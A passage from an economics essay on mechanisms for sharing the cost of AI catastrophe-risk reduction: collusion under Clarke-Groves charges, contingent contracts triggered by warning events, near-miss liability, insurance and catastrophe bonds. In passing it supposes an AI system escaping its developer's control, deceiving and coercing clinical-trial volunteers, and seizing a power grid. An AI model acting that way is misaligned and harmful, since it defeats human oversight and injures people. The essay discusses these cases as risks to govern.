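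Baliga and Maskin acknowledge that the mechanism requires everyone to know how the weights are distributed, and that it can have equilibria besides the honest one. Rival governments probably lack that shared knowledge, and their estimates are unlikely to be independent.

### Two parties can lie together

When honesty is a dominant strategy, no party can gain by lying alone, but two parties may still gain by colluding. If B states 15% instead of 10% under Clarke's charges, effort rises from 36 units to 49. A gains 2.5 units, B loses 1 and C falls to −5. A could pay B 2 units for the lie, leaving both better off at C's expense. No other pair of reports would give A and B a larger joint gain.

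C can make B a similar offer. If B states 5%, effort falls to 25, and C gains as much as A would have gained from the exaggeration.

| Party | Net benefit if B states 10% | If B states 15% | If B states 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22.5 | 25 | 19 |
| B | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| C | −1.5 | −5 | 1 |
| All three | 33 | 31 | 31 |

B has the most moderate belief and the least reason of its own to lie, so both sides would compete to influence its report. Returning the surplus through the balanced refunds described above makes this worse, because A then gains 4 units from B's exaggeration while B still loses only 1.

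Green and Laffont proved in 1979 that no Clarke–Groves mechanism can prevent such collusion, even if only one coalition can form. The economists Nicolaus Tideman and Gordon Tullock had defended these mechanisms in 1977 by arguing that markets and majority votes have the same weakness. Governments, however, are unusually well placed to exploit it, because they negotiate in private and can return a favour in trade or defence, where the organiser would not see it.

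### Experiments on truth-telling

People often fail to report truthfully under these mechanisms even when they have no one to collude with. *The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited* (Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber, 2011) summarises earlier tests. In a 2000 experiment by Greg Attiyeh and colleagues, fewer than 10% of participants revealed what the public good was worth to them, and practice did not help. A 1983 field trial by Tideman also suggested that people misreport, but its conditions were not controlled enough to measure how often.

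One explanation is that honesty rarely looks better than the alternatives. If a project will go ahead whatever a participant says, every report earns the same. Mori and Kawagoe (2001) tested this with a yes-or-no decision on a project of fixed size. They gave some participants only the rules, let others experience many valuations, and gave a third group detailed tables of what each report would earn. Participants with the tables chose the honest report significantly more often. Gantner and colleagues report that they did so in nearly half of cases.

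Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point to another weakness: many mechanisms with an honest dominant strategy also have bad equilibria. Suppose A values a programme at 5 units and B would lose 4 from it, so it should go ahead. If B claims a loss of 10, A would have to pay a charge of 10 to get the programme, so A does just as well by reporting zero as by reporting 5. If A reports zero, B pays no charge for its lie. Neither party then has a reason to change its report, and the programme is rejected.

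In *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006), Timothy Cason and colleagues compared a mechanism that has such equilibria with one that doesn't. Groups reached the honest outcome 50% of the time under the first and 81% under the second. The three-party example is of the second kind, because a party that lies always loses (w − θ)²/4, where θ is its true weight. But a party that misstates its belief by one percentage point loses only 0.04 units, which may be too little to make a ministry careful.

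Gantner and colleagues studied collusion with 80 participants at the University of Innsbruck. Groups of five decided on four projects in each of ten rounds, and everyone knew everyone else's valuations. Two of the projects divided the group:

- One project cost each of the three majority members 20 points and gave each of the two minority members 40. It was worth adopting, with a total benefit of 20.
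- The other gave each majority member 10 points and cost each minority member 40, a total loss of 50.

Participants could report any value from −60 to 60 in steps of 10. If all three majority members reported −60 for the first project and 60 for the second, they got the outcome they wanted on both and paid no charge.

Without communication, few groups managed this. They adopted the majority's preferred combination of projects in 27.5% of rounds. They adopted the efficient combination in 35% of all rounds and 54% of the last three. When members of the same side could chat by computer for five minutes, the majority's preferred combination won 63% of the first three rounds and 92% of the last three. Their agreements were not binding, and they had no way to pay one another, whereas governments would have both money and diplomatic channels.

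These results don't show that a simpler method would do worse. In *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, participants who knew one another's payoffs achieved a larger surplus with voluntary contributions than with the pivotal mechanism, but in Healy's experiment a Clarke–Groves mechanism did best. Governments with economists on staff should understand the rules better than laboratory participants, though they would also be quicker to see the gains from collusion.

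### When A's evidence would change C's estimate

The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy assumes that each party's weight is a private taste, but the evidence behind A's estimate of catastrophe risk might also change C's estimate.

Suppose A has tested a new AI model. If the model failed, A believes the risk is 15%, and C would believe it is 10% if it knew the result. If the model passed, A and C both believe the risk is 5%. B believes it is 10% either way. After a failure, if each party honestly reports its current belief, the resulting effort is 36 units. If A shared its evidence, the weights would be 6, 4 and 4, and the efficient effort would be 49.

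The organiser could ask A for the test result and raise C's weight to 4 if A reports a failure. But A's payment includes the others' benefit, which the organiser would then calculate partly from A's claim. If the model passed, A nets 2.5 units by saying so and 7.5 by falsely reporting a failure, because the organiser credits A with 14 units of benefit that C doesn't receive.

In this case the organiser can remove A's temptation to lie by using C's raised weight to calculate H as well, so that A ends up with −3 if it lies. With this change, honesty is best for A only if the others are honest too, so honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. The change also relies on A's evidence being a single fact.

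Jehiel and Moldovanu (2000) show in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* that such repairs generally fail if a party's evidence has more than one dimension. Suppose the parties must choose between a testing programme and a security programme, and only A has evidence of how well each would work. Testing is worth t to A and t to the others combined, while security is worth g to A and 3g to the others combined. Testing is therefore the better choice if 2t is more than 4g.

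The organiser can steer A's choice only by attaching a bonus to one of the programmes. The bonus for a given programme cannot depend on A's account of its evidence, because A would then give whichever account paid more. But no fixed bonus is right for all evidence. When t = 2 and g = 1, the programmes are equally good overall, so A should be indifferent, which requires a bonus of 1 for security. When t = 4 and g = 2, they are again equally good, but indifference requires a bonus of 2. If the bonus is set at 1.5 and A's evidence gives t = 2.2 and g = 1, A chooses security, although testing is better overall.

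Honesty and efficiency are compatible here only if A's evidence changes the programmes' relative value to A in the same way as it changes their relative value to everyone. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that this condition holds if the evidence matters only to A, or if it matters equally to all parties, but otherwise only by coincidence. A catastrophe that would harm everyone alike is fairly close to the second case. That case no longer applies if one party would lose more sales from testing than the others, or if the parties draw different conclusions from the same result.

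The theorem assumes that the parties' evidence is independent, but one laboratory's test results help to predict another's, so the theorem's conclusion may be avoidable here. Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite (2023) use such correlations to elicit the evidence in a first stage, followed by a second stage that resembles a Clarke–Groves mechanism. McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems*, report that small changes to the payments are enough if each party is informationally small, meaning that its evidence adds little to what the others jointly know. A company with sole access to its unreleased model is not informationally small. Jehiel and Moldovanu note that earlier mechanisms based on correlation may need unlimited payments when the correlation is weak.

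Clarke's principle can also reward parties for their evidence. In Conitzer's *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2009), each party reports what it knows, and the mechanism calculates the probability from these reports. A party receives the score of the forecast based on everyone's information, minus the score of the forecast without its own. Suppose A's test result raises the forecast from 5% to 15%. Under the quadratic rule with b = 400, A receives 72 units if the catastrophe happens and pays 8 if it doesn't. Its expected gain is 4 units at the 15% forecast. A party that only repeats what others have reported receives nothing.

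For practical use, Conitzer suggests separating the people who hold information from those who turn it into a probability. Under this arrangement, companies could submit test results to the independent panel suggested earlier. But the theory requires all parties to hold the same view before they see any evidence. The mechanism also has to score the forecast against an outcome, which brings back the problem of collecting payments after a catastrophe.

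### Waiting to see what the others gained

*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) avoids the impossibility result by splitting the mechanism into two stages. First, the parties report their evidence and the organiser makes the decision. After seeing the outcome, the parties report what they gained, and the organiser bases the payments on those reports. If A falsely claims a failed test, its payment no longer includes the benefit it predicted for C. Suppose C could observe that the programme was worth only 14 units to it, half of what A's claim implied. A would then end up with −6.5 units by lying, compared with 2.5 by being honest.

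C's second report doesn't affect C's own payment, so C has no reason either to lie or to be honest. *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* proposes a change that makes honesty strictly better for C. The parties may still be unwilling to participate. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example of trade between two parties in which the two-stage version never guarantees that both will want to take part.

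With catastrophic risk, C cannot observe what the programme was worth to it. Safety effort lowers the probability of a catastrophe, but if none happens, C can't tell whether the programme prevented one. The realized payoffs are losses of 400 units each if a catastrophe happens and zero otherwise. A's second-stage payment would therefore be a charge of 800 units after a catastrophe, to cover B's and C's losses.

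Even if the organiser could collect that charge, A would have an incentive to lie if the parties disagreed for reasons other than evidence. A would bear the full loss of 1,200 units and the full cost of effort, and would judge both by its own 15% estimate. It would want 81 units of effort and would state 30% to get them. In the same position, C would want only 9 units and would state 0%.

If nobody can collect after a catastrophe, the charge for the others' losses disappears, but A still has to pay for any extra effort. Its net benefit, apart from a fixed amount, is then 6√r − r, the same as if it acted alone. A wants 9 units of effort, which B's and C's honest reports would already produce, so it does best to report a risk of zero.

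## Contracts that tie burdens to what later happens

Payments that depend on a catastrophe may never arrive, because there may be nobody left to collect them. The parties could instead agree to pay more if an earlier event, the contract's *trigger*, occurs, provided they would all survive it and could all observe it. The organiser then doesn't need to ask anyone for a probability. The more likely a party thinks the trigger is, the more it expects to pay, so parties that disagree may accept the same contract. This works well if the evidence comes early enough to act on and nobody can tamper with it. Neither condition is certain with AI, and insurers, developers and governments have yet to agree on a trigger.

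### A carbon tax that follows the temperature

The economist Ross McKitrick (2007), in *Calling the Carbon Bluff*, proposed this approach for climate policy, where people who feared dangerous warming and people who doubted it had reached a stalemate. His tax on carbon dioxide emissions would follow a formula:

tax in dollars per tonne = 20 × average temperature anomaly over the past three years.

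The anomaly is how far the temperature exceeds its 1979–1998 average, in degrees Celsius. McKitrick chose the temperature of the tropical troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere over the tropics, because climate models predict that greenhouse gases will warm it earlier and more strongly than the surface. Two research teams estimate this temperature from satellite data. In 2007 their anomalies were 0.18 and 0.29 degrees, averaging 0.235, so the tax would have started at $4.70.

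Both sides should expect this formula to produce the policy they want. Climate models forecast warming of 0.2 to 1.2 degrees per decade in the tropical troposphere, which would raise the tax by $4 to $24 per decade. At the upper end, the tax could pass $200 by 2100. Sceptics could point out that the temperature had risen by only 0.08 degrees in the previous decade, a rate that would add $1.60 per decade. If the temperature fell far enough, the tax would become a subsidy. McKitrick argued that the only losers would be people who had misrepresented their views, such as an opponent of climate policy who privately expects a crisis.

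The tax would also reward accurate forecasting. A company planning a power plant needs to know what the tax will be in ten or twenty years, so it would lose money by relying on a forecast it knew to be wrong. McKitrick's 2013 version of the proposal, *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions*, started the tax at about $10 and added a colleague's idea for a futures market, in which companies could fix their tax costs up to 30 years ahead. A scientist who expected rapid warming could buy these contracts while they were cheap. Their price would reflect what traders believed about the climate, and the winners could collect because the world would still be functioning when the tax came due.

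*Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule* (McKitrick and Lee, 2017) models how people would vote on such a tax. Suppose three voters each want the tax to rise by $20 per degree of warming, but they expect warming of 0.08, 0.4 and 1.2 degrees over the next decade, so they want increases of $1.60, $8 and $24. A fixed increase of $8 suits only the middle voter. Under the temperature formula, all three expect the increase they want. McKitrick and Lee find that the formula attracts a majority however far beliefs diverge, while support for a fixed policy falls as disagreement widens.

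They also report that this support is fairly robust to strategic voting by dishonest people. That is plausible, because once the formula is in place the tax depends on the temperature, which voters cannot change by exaggerating the danger. But people can still be dishonest when they negotiate the formula. The three voters above disagree about warming but agree that each degree should add $20. Someone who wants a higher tax for other reasons could claim to believe that a degree does ten times as much damage, and temperature readings would not show whether that was true.

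### Whether the starting rate takes a side

The economist Robert Murphy (2010), in *When Murphy Debates McKitrick, the Temperature Rises*, objected that a low starting rate already favours the sceptics. People who think emissions are doing severe damage now would have to accept a tax they consider far too low while they waited for the evidence. He illustrated this with the reverse proposal, a tax that would start at $100 per tonne and fall whenever warming lagged behind the models' forecasts. Sceptics should expect this tax to drop quickly, but they would hardly agree to it. Refusing either version therefore doesn't prove that someone is lying about their forecast.

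A steeper formula would not fully solve this. Murphy thought the tax might have to increase twentyfold at the first sign of warming to win over the most worried. But temperatures vary naturally, so a brief warm spell could then trigger a huge, needless tax. In an earlier post on the blog MasterResource, he described the opposite error, in which natural cooling hides the underlying trend for five years and the tax stays low while the time to act runs out. He also doubted that politicians would cut the tax if temperatures fell, since by then they would depend on the revenue.

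McKitrick replied that every policy has to start somewhere, and that his would at least correct itself as evidence arrived. This is a good argument against a tax that never responds to evidence, but it does not settle who should bear the burden of waiting. McKitrick expected the tax to start low and taper off, and called it "a near approximation to doing nothing", which was roughly the policy he preferred.

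### Paying more if a warning event occurs

An AI agreement could use the same principle. Suppose A, B and C each pay 2 units now and promise to pay 40 more if a named warning event occurs within five years. The event might be an AI system escaping its developer's control and causing serious damage. A thinks the event is 40% likely, B 20% and C 5%.

| Party | Chance of the event | Payment now | Expected later payment | Total expected payment |
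|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| B | 20% | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 5% | 2 | 2 | 4 |

These totals are close to the 18, 12 and 6 units that the parties would pay under proportional shares if they reported honestly. But A cannot lower its payment here by pretending to be less worried, because its payment doesn't depend on anything it says.

The contract depends on beliefs about the warning event, which can differ much more than beliefs about catastrophe. A, B and C put the risk of catastrophe at 15%, 10% and 5%, but their probabilities for the warning event differ by 20 points between A and B and by 15 points between B and C. If they agreed on how often the event would occur with and without a catastrophe on the way, each of these gaps could be at most five points. They must therefore also disagree about how good a warning the event would be.

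Suppose they all think that 90% of catastrophes would come after such an event. A must then believe that the event has a 31% chance of happening even if no catastrophe is on the way. For C, that chance is only 0.5%. The event would therefore change C's mind the most:

| Party | Belief in catastrophe now | After the event | If the event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 34% | 2.5% |
| B | 10% | 45% | 1.3% |
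| C | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |

The best argument for contingent burdens is that C can promise 40 units now without conceding that the others are right. C sees little reason to spend money today, but by its own beliefs it would want to spend heavily after the event.

Murphy's objection applies here too. Together, the three parties pay only 6 units at the start, less than the 9 A would spend without an agreement. In the mirror-image contract, each would pay 42 units now and get 40 back if the event didn't happen. Ignoring interest, every party's expected payment would be the same as before, but the organiser would have 126 units at once, more than enough to remove all the risk. If it spent them and the event never happened, it would owe refunds of 120 units that it no longer had, and C would think nearly all the money had been wasted.

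### Letting each party choose its contract

The organiser can learn something about the parties' beliefs by letting each choose between the contingent contract and paying 12 units now with nothing owed later. A party that thinks the event has probability q expects to pay 2 + 40q under the contingent contract. This equals 12 when q is 25%, so anyone above 25% prefers to pay now. A pays now and expects to save 6 units by doing so, while B and C choose the contingent contract.

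The organiser can learn more about the parties' beliefs by offering more contracts. Suppose it adds one with a burden of 5 units now and 22 after the event. This contract has the lowest expected burden of the three for anyone who thinks the event is between about 17% and 32% likely, so B chooses it, with an expected burden of 9.4 units. Each party has now picked a different contract. With enough options, the menu becomes a proper scoring rule for the event, since each party minimises its expected burden by choosing the contract designed for its own belief.

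Like other scoring rules, the menu works only if the parties have no other stake in what they choose. Suppose choosing to pay now brings a party an extra benefit s, because of how the others respond. In the original menu of two contracts, it then pays now if q is above

(10 − s)/40.

Each unit of stake moves the dividing line by 2.5 percentage points. If A expects the others to treat an early payment as a sign of alarm and charge A 7 units more in the next negotiation, the line rises to 42.5% and A chooses the contingent contract. If C can shame its rivals into contributions worth 9 units to C, the line falls to 2.5% and C pays now, even though it thinks the event is only 5% likely.

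A stake can arise even if nobody else reacts. If the organiser spends money on safety as it comes in, B raises early effort from 16 units to 26 by paying now. B values this increase at 4.4 units and expects to lose only 2 units by paying now, so it pays now even though it is below the 25% line. The organiser could prevent this by setting the early safety budget before the parties choose and borrowing to cover any shortfall.

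Delaying payment also makes the contingent contract more attractive. At 5% interest, 40 units due in five years are worth about 31 today, which raises the dividing line from 25% to 32%. A party that sees a 50% chance of avoiding the later payment pays now only if it thinks the event is more than 50% likely, so even A would choose the contingent contract. Risk aversion has the opposite effect, since a cautious party may pay 12 units to avoid a small chance of owing 40.

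The menu is unsuitable if the parties can cause the event themselves. A developer that knew its own system was likely to escape would pay 12 units in advance. It would then owe nothing if the system escaped, so it would have less reason to prevent an escape.

### What could serve as a trigger

Capability thresholds would give the earliest warning. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises that if a model reaches a specified capability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer will put specified safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety policies that use such thresholds. The duty usually falls on the developer, which can also revise the policy. A contract between several parties could require all of them to contribute when tests show that a model has reached the threshold.

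Such a trigger can be precise. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026. Without human help, it could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. If governments had named this capability in a contract a year earlier, their payments would have come due before any catastrophe. But the same capability helps defenders find and repair vulnerabilities, so some governments might have objected that it was no sign of danger. Thresholds can also become outdated quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, an eightfold increase in a year.

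Incidents are better evidence that something has gone wrong, but their number depends on how widely people use AI and how carefully they report problems. If use quadrupled while incidents per use halved, the total would still double. A contract based on the total would charge everyone more even though AI had become safer. Trout and colleagues therefore compare incidents with usage. They also recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a shared database for insurers.

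Insurers have long used triggers in catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. An *indemnity trigger* depends on the losses of whoever bought the cover. This matches the payment to the harm, but gives the buyer less reason to limit losses, a problem called moral hazard. A *parametric trigger* depends on a physical measurement, such as wind speed. It is transparent and hard for the buyer to influence, but creates *basis risk*, the chance that the payment won't match the loss. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) describes a compromise in which a computer model estimates the loss from the storm's features.

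AI triggers face the same trade-offs:

| Trigger | Possible AI version | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | A judgment against a developer | Follows actual harm | May take years |
| Parametric | An AI system gains unauthorised access to more than a set amount of computing power | Fast | May not match the harm |
| Industry-wide losses | Total losses from AI pass a set sum | No need to decide which company was at fault | Careful companies share the cost of others' failures |
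| Modelled loss | A model estimates the damage from a cyberattack's features | Harder to inflate than reported losses | Needs a reliable model of AI disasters |
| Capability test | A model completes a specified dangerous task | Comes before any harm | Developers may influence the test |

### Liability for near misses

Courts could also tie burdens to evidence. When a company's AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the company would pay punitive damages for the possible catastrophe on top of the ordinary damages that compensate the victims. The law professor Gabriel Weil explained this proposal in the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Ordinary damages cannot deter a company from risking human extinction, because nobody could sue afterwards, and they deter poorly once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company.

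In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer evidently could not control the system, and could not have been confident beforehand that its failure would be so limited. A jury would estimate the risk of catastrophe that the developer should have recognised when it released the system, and base punitive damages on that estimate.

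The damages could be very large. In another of Weil's illustrations, a system has a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. The expected loss is 100 lives from the smaller disaster and about 8,000 from extinction. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US regulators use, the expected harm is about $81 billion. If such a system had only a 10% chance of causing a near miss that led to a lawsuit, the damages would have to be about $810 billion for the developer to face the full expected cost. Weil believes current insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion.

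This approach still depends on beliefs, because the jury has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Weil expects each side to bring experts, and accepts that awards will be imprecise. He argues that this matters little as long as juries don't err systematically in one direction, since developers respond to the damages they expect on average. But a developer's response also depends on how likely it thinks a near miss is. Suppose a system carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that would cost A, B and C 1,200 units in total, and has a 40% chance of causing a near miss first. If damages after a near miss are 300 units, the developer's expected payment is 120 units, which equals the expected harm. But a developer that puts the chance of a near miss at 5% expects to pay only 15 units, so it takes too little care.

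Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage required for more capable models. An insurer that thought the near miss 40% likely would charge at least 120 units, whatever the developer believed. The developer would have to persuade the insurer that the system was safe or do without it.

The proposal also works only if near misses are fairly likely before a catastrophe, or if developers at least expect them. Weil acknowledges that some kinds of catastrophe might come without one. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he concedes that companies might eliminate the small incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. For example, a developer could train its system not to deceive trial volunteers without fixing whatever might lead the system to seize control of a power grid. He would therefore impose large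 punitive damages only where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

Existing US law does not allow most of this. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil found no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if they had taken reasonable care. Victims would not have to prove negligence, but the rule would give no early warning because it would apply only after a catastrophe.

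### Compulsory insurance and catastrophe bonds

Insurance can reduce risk or increase it. An insured company has less to lose from an accident, but its insurer has reason to inspect it, charge it more for dangerous practices, or refuse cover. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews cases in which insurers improved safety and others in which they underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. For AI, he recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. He would not let a developer satisfy the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. The insurer would base premiums on its own assessment, unlike the fee he proposed earlier, which was based on a survey.

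Trout and colleagues suggest a structure like the one the United States uses for nuclear accidents. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government takes responsibility for the rest. The second layer gives every company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. In a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Benjamin Friedman similarly proposes requiring leading AI companies to pay jointly for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could afford.

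Developers could also raise money from investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes bonds in which investors put money into a separate fund and the developer pays them a yearly return. If an event specified in the bond occurs, the fund uses the money for compensation and the investors lose it. Since the fund holds the money from the start, victims' compensation doesn't depend on the developer's finances. Part of each developer's payment would depend on an independent index of safety practices, so careful developers would pay less.

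The proposal estimates that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money per year and would demand yearly payments of five to seven times that amount, or 10–14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350–500 million of cover. That would be a modest start, since even $500 million would cover only half a percent of the roughly $100 billion in direct damage from the disaster Trout and colleagues consider.

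The price of a bond would reveal investors' beliefs only if we knew how much extra return they demanded for uncertainty. A yearly return of 12% implies an expected loss of 2% if the extra return is five times the expected loss (2% + 10%), but 4% if it is twice the expected loss (4% + 8%). An AI disaster would probably also cause AI companies' shares to fall, so investors who already own those shares would demand a higher return even if they thought a disaster no more likely than other investors did. Trout and colleagues add that investors know far less about advanced models than the developers do, so the bonds would still need costly audits and risk assessments.

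### Why insurers have no agreed AI trigger

The most basic obstacle to insuring AI is the lack of past losses from which to estimate probabilities, which AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the core challenge. Storm insurers can check how often a given wind speed has coincided with a given amount of damage. Nobody can do this for an AI system that gains unauthorised access to computing power, so a parametric trigger might pay out after a harmless episode or fail to pay after a disaster. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, cite the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, when a faulty security update disabled millions of computers, as evidence that parametric triggers can fail to match actual losses.

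People also disagree about what counts as an AI loss. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They note that an insurer could treat the same loss as a cyberattack, a professional mistake, a faulty product or an AI failure. If an employee follows an AI system's bad advice and causes an explosion, a trigger based on "losses caused by AI" could lead to years of litigation. Trout and colleagues recommend that industry bodies write standard definitions and triggers for AI policies.

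Many losses could also come from the same source. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Leung and colleagues consider this the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers, who normally rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year. An insurer might be willing to define a trigger for one company's loss but not for a failure that led all of the insurer's customers to claim together.

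Combining triggers might help. Under the AI Frontiers proposal, a technical failure could move money into a locked account, which would pay out once a court confirmed liability. This would secure the money quickly, but victims would still have to wait for the court. Even for natural disasters, *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (2026) leaves open when a combined trigger is worth the added complexity.

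### Evidence that comes too late or proves little

A contingent contract protects people only if the trigger comes early enough for the money to work. Suppose the organiser spends only the 6 units it collects at the start, which removes 24% of the risk, and the 120 units it receives after the trigger are enough to remove the rest. Spending the efficient 36 units at the start would instead remove 60%. The contingent contract leaves less risk than that only if the trigger would come in time for at least 47% of catastrophes. With the menu of two contracts, A's early payment raises initial effort to 16 units and lowers the required share to a third, but no one knows the true share for AI.

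McKitrick answered the objection that the tax would come too late by arguing that investors would anticipate it. Developers might likewise improve safety before a trigger to avoid the later charge. But a developer prepares only for charges it expects, so developers who think the trigger is unlikely would do the least. Warming also happens gradually, which gives sceptical investors time to change their minds. An AI system, however, might gain a dangerous capability in a single training run.

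If the trigger does not occur, that is only weak evidence about who was right. A thought there was a 60% chance of no event, and C thought there was a 95% chance. Someone who initially considered their views equally likely to be right should still give A's view a 39% chance after five years without the event, and an 89% chance if the event occurred. Parties that treat a period without the event as proof that the risk was never serious would therefore cut their contributions too soon.

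The warning event might also fail to happen because efforts to prevent it worked. Similarly, temperatures could stay low because an expected tax had reduced emissions, though McKitrick wrote that if the tax didn't go up, it shouldn't have. In the AI example, suppose the parties already fund 36 units of effort by other means, and this reduces the chance of the warning event by 60%. A would then put that chance at 16% instead of 40% and choose the contingent contract, just as C does. The organiser could not tell from A's choice whether A had little fear of AI or great confidence in the safety programme.

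### Hidden and invented triggers

AI triggers often depend on events inside the companies that would have to pay, which those companies can try to hide. A trigger based on the temperature of the tropical troposphere doesn't have this problem. Suppose a system escapes inside a company on C's territory. C owes 40 units if it discloses the escape and nothing if it successfully hides it. If inspectors would discover a hidden escape 25% of the time, C has reason to disclose only if the fine for concealment is at least 120 units on top of the original payment.

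Developers can influence capability tests without hiding anything. They could test a model without the tools that make it dangerous, stop just below the threshold, or give it fewer attempts than a real attacker would make. Independent testers with full access to the model would reduce this problem. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of advanced models. This would let insurers price dangers that no private tester could measure, but a government whose own payment depended on the scores would have a conflict of interest.

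Some parties would gain from a false alarm. After the event, A would owe nothing beyond the 12 units it had already paid, while B and C would owe 80 units between them. If the organiser spent this money on safety, effort would rise from 16 units to 96, an increase that A values at about 35 units. A therefore has reason to exaggerate an ambiguous incident, especially one in a rival's laboratory. An agreement would need an arbiter whom both sides trusted and who had no stake in the payments.

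### Payers who cannot pay

A company that owes more than it owns has no further financial reason to avoid harm, as Weil explains in Noema. A developer with assets of 100 units loses the same amount whether damages after a near miss are 100 or 300. If the chance of a near miss is 40%, it expects to lose 40 units instead of the 120 it would expect to lose if it could pay in full.

The parties could instead pay in advance and recover the money if all goes well. *Incentivizing Negative Emissions Through Carbon Shares* (Lemoine, 2020) proposes that carbon emitters post a bond, which finances an asset they can sell. The regulator reduces the asset's value as climate damage appears. A later version, *Informationally Efficient Climate Policy* (2022), treats such markets as a way to measure damage as well as charge for it.

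In the AI example, each party would pay its 2 units and deposit another 40, which it would get back if the warning event didn't happen. The loans described earlier didn't work with a full deposit, because a party that expected to die in a catastrophe cared only about the world in which it survived. A full deposit doesn't cause that problem here, because the parties survive the warning event and care about losing the 40 units. But it ties up money they could use elsewhere, including for safety.

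If the parties could sell their claims to the deposits, the price would reveal something about their beliefs. Ignoring interest, a claim to 40 units is worth 24 to A, 32 to B and 38 to C. A could sell its claim to C for 32, which implies a 20% chance of the event, and both would expect to gain. But A would then lose nothing if the event happened, and C would lose 80 units instead of 40. The trade would leave C, which takes the danger least seriously, with the strongest reason both to prevent a warning event and to conceal one. A deposit must also be kept out of the payer's reach, which is harder to arrange for a government than for a company.

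## What blocks these mechanisms between sovereign states

A legislature can force a company to take part in a mechanism, and a court can collect what the company owes. But a state can refuse to join an agreement, leave it later or stop paying, and no higher authority can prevent this. Barrett concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that treaties between states must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each state finds it worthwhile to join and comply. In the three-party example, an efficient agreement barely meets this condition even if all the parties know each other's weights.

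### Why a party gains by staying out

Suppose A, B and C agree on Lindahl shares and report honestly. They fund 36 units of effort and receive net benefits of 18, 12 and 6, respectively. If C stays out, A and B choose the efficient level for the two of them, (6 + 4)²/4 = 25 units. C values this at 10 and pays nothing, so it gets 10 instead of 6. If B stays out, A and C choose 16 units, and B gets 16 instead of 12. If A stays out, B and C choose 9 units, and A still gets 18.

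Baliga and Maskin show that under these shares a party gains by staying out whenever the others' weights add up to more than its own. The smaller agreements fail for the same reason:

| Members | Effort | A's net benefit | B's net benefit | C's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| A and B | 25 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | 16 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| B and C | 9 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
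| None | 9 | 9 | 12 | 6 |

In an agreement with A alone, B keeps 10 units but would get 12 by leaving A to act by itself. C would also leave an agreement with A, and B and C would each leave an agreement with the other. The only effort left is the 9 units that A would supply anyway. Baliga and Maskin conclude that a government or "some other coercive authority" has to impose the outcome. Other models show only slightly more cooperation. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) reports that at most three countries take part in a standard model of climate agreements.

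The parties could try to keep everyone in by dividing the cost differently. They have a total net benefit of 36 units to share, and whether that is enough depends on what each party expects to happen if it refuses.

| If one party refuses, the others | A needs | B needs | C needs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead without it | 18 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Abandon the agreement and act alone | 9 | 12 | 6 | 27 |
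| Make no effort at all | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 |

If the others could commit to abandoning the agreement, 9 units would be left over to reward everyone for joining. Baliga and Maskin doubt that this threat is credible, and the example supports their doubt. If C refused, A could keep B in a two-party agreement by taking over 3 units of B's cost. A would have 12 and B 13, so both would be better off than if nobody cooperated. C can therefore expect them to go ahead without it.

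A is in a weaker position, because if it refused, B and C could wait for it to supply 9 units by itself. If A expects that, the three parties need only 9 + 16 + 10 = 35 units, and a deal is barely possible. A would have to bear at least 26 of the 36 units of cost, for a gain of at most 1 over acting alone. Baliga and Maskin add that if holding out brings special terms, every party has a reason to hold out.

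### Climate agreements with private costs

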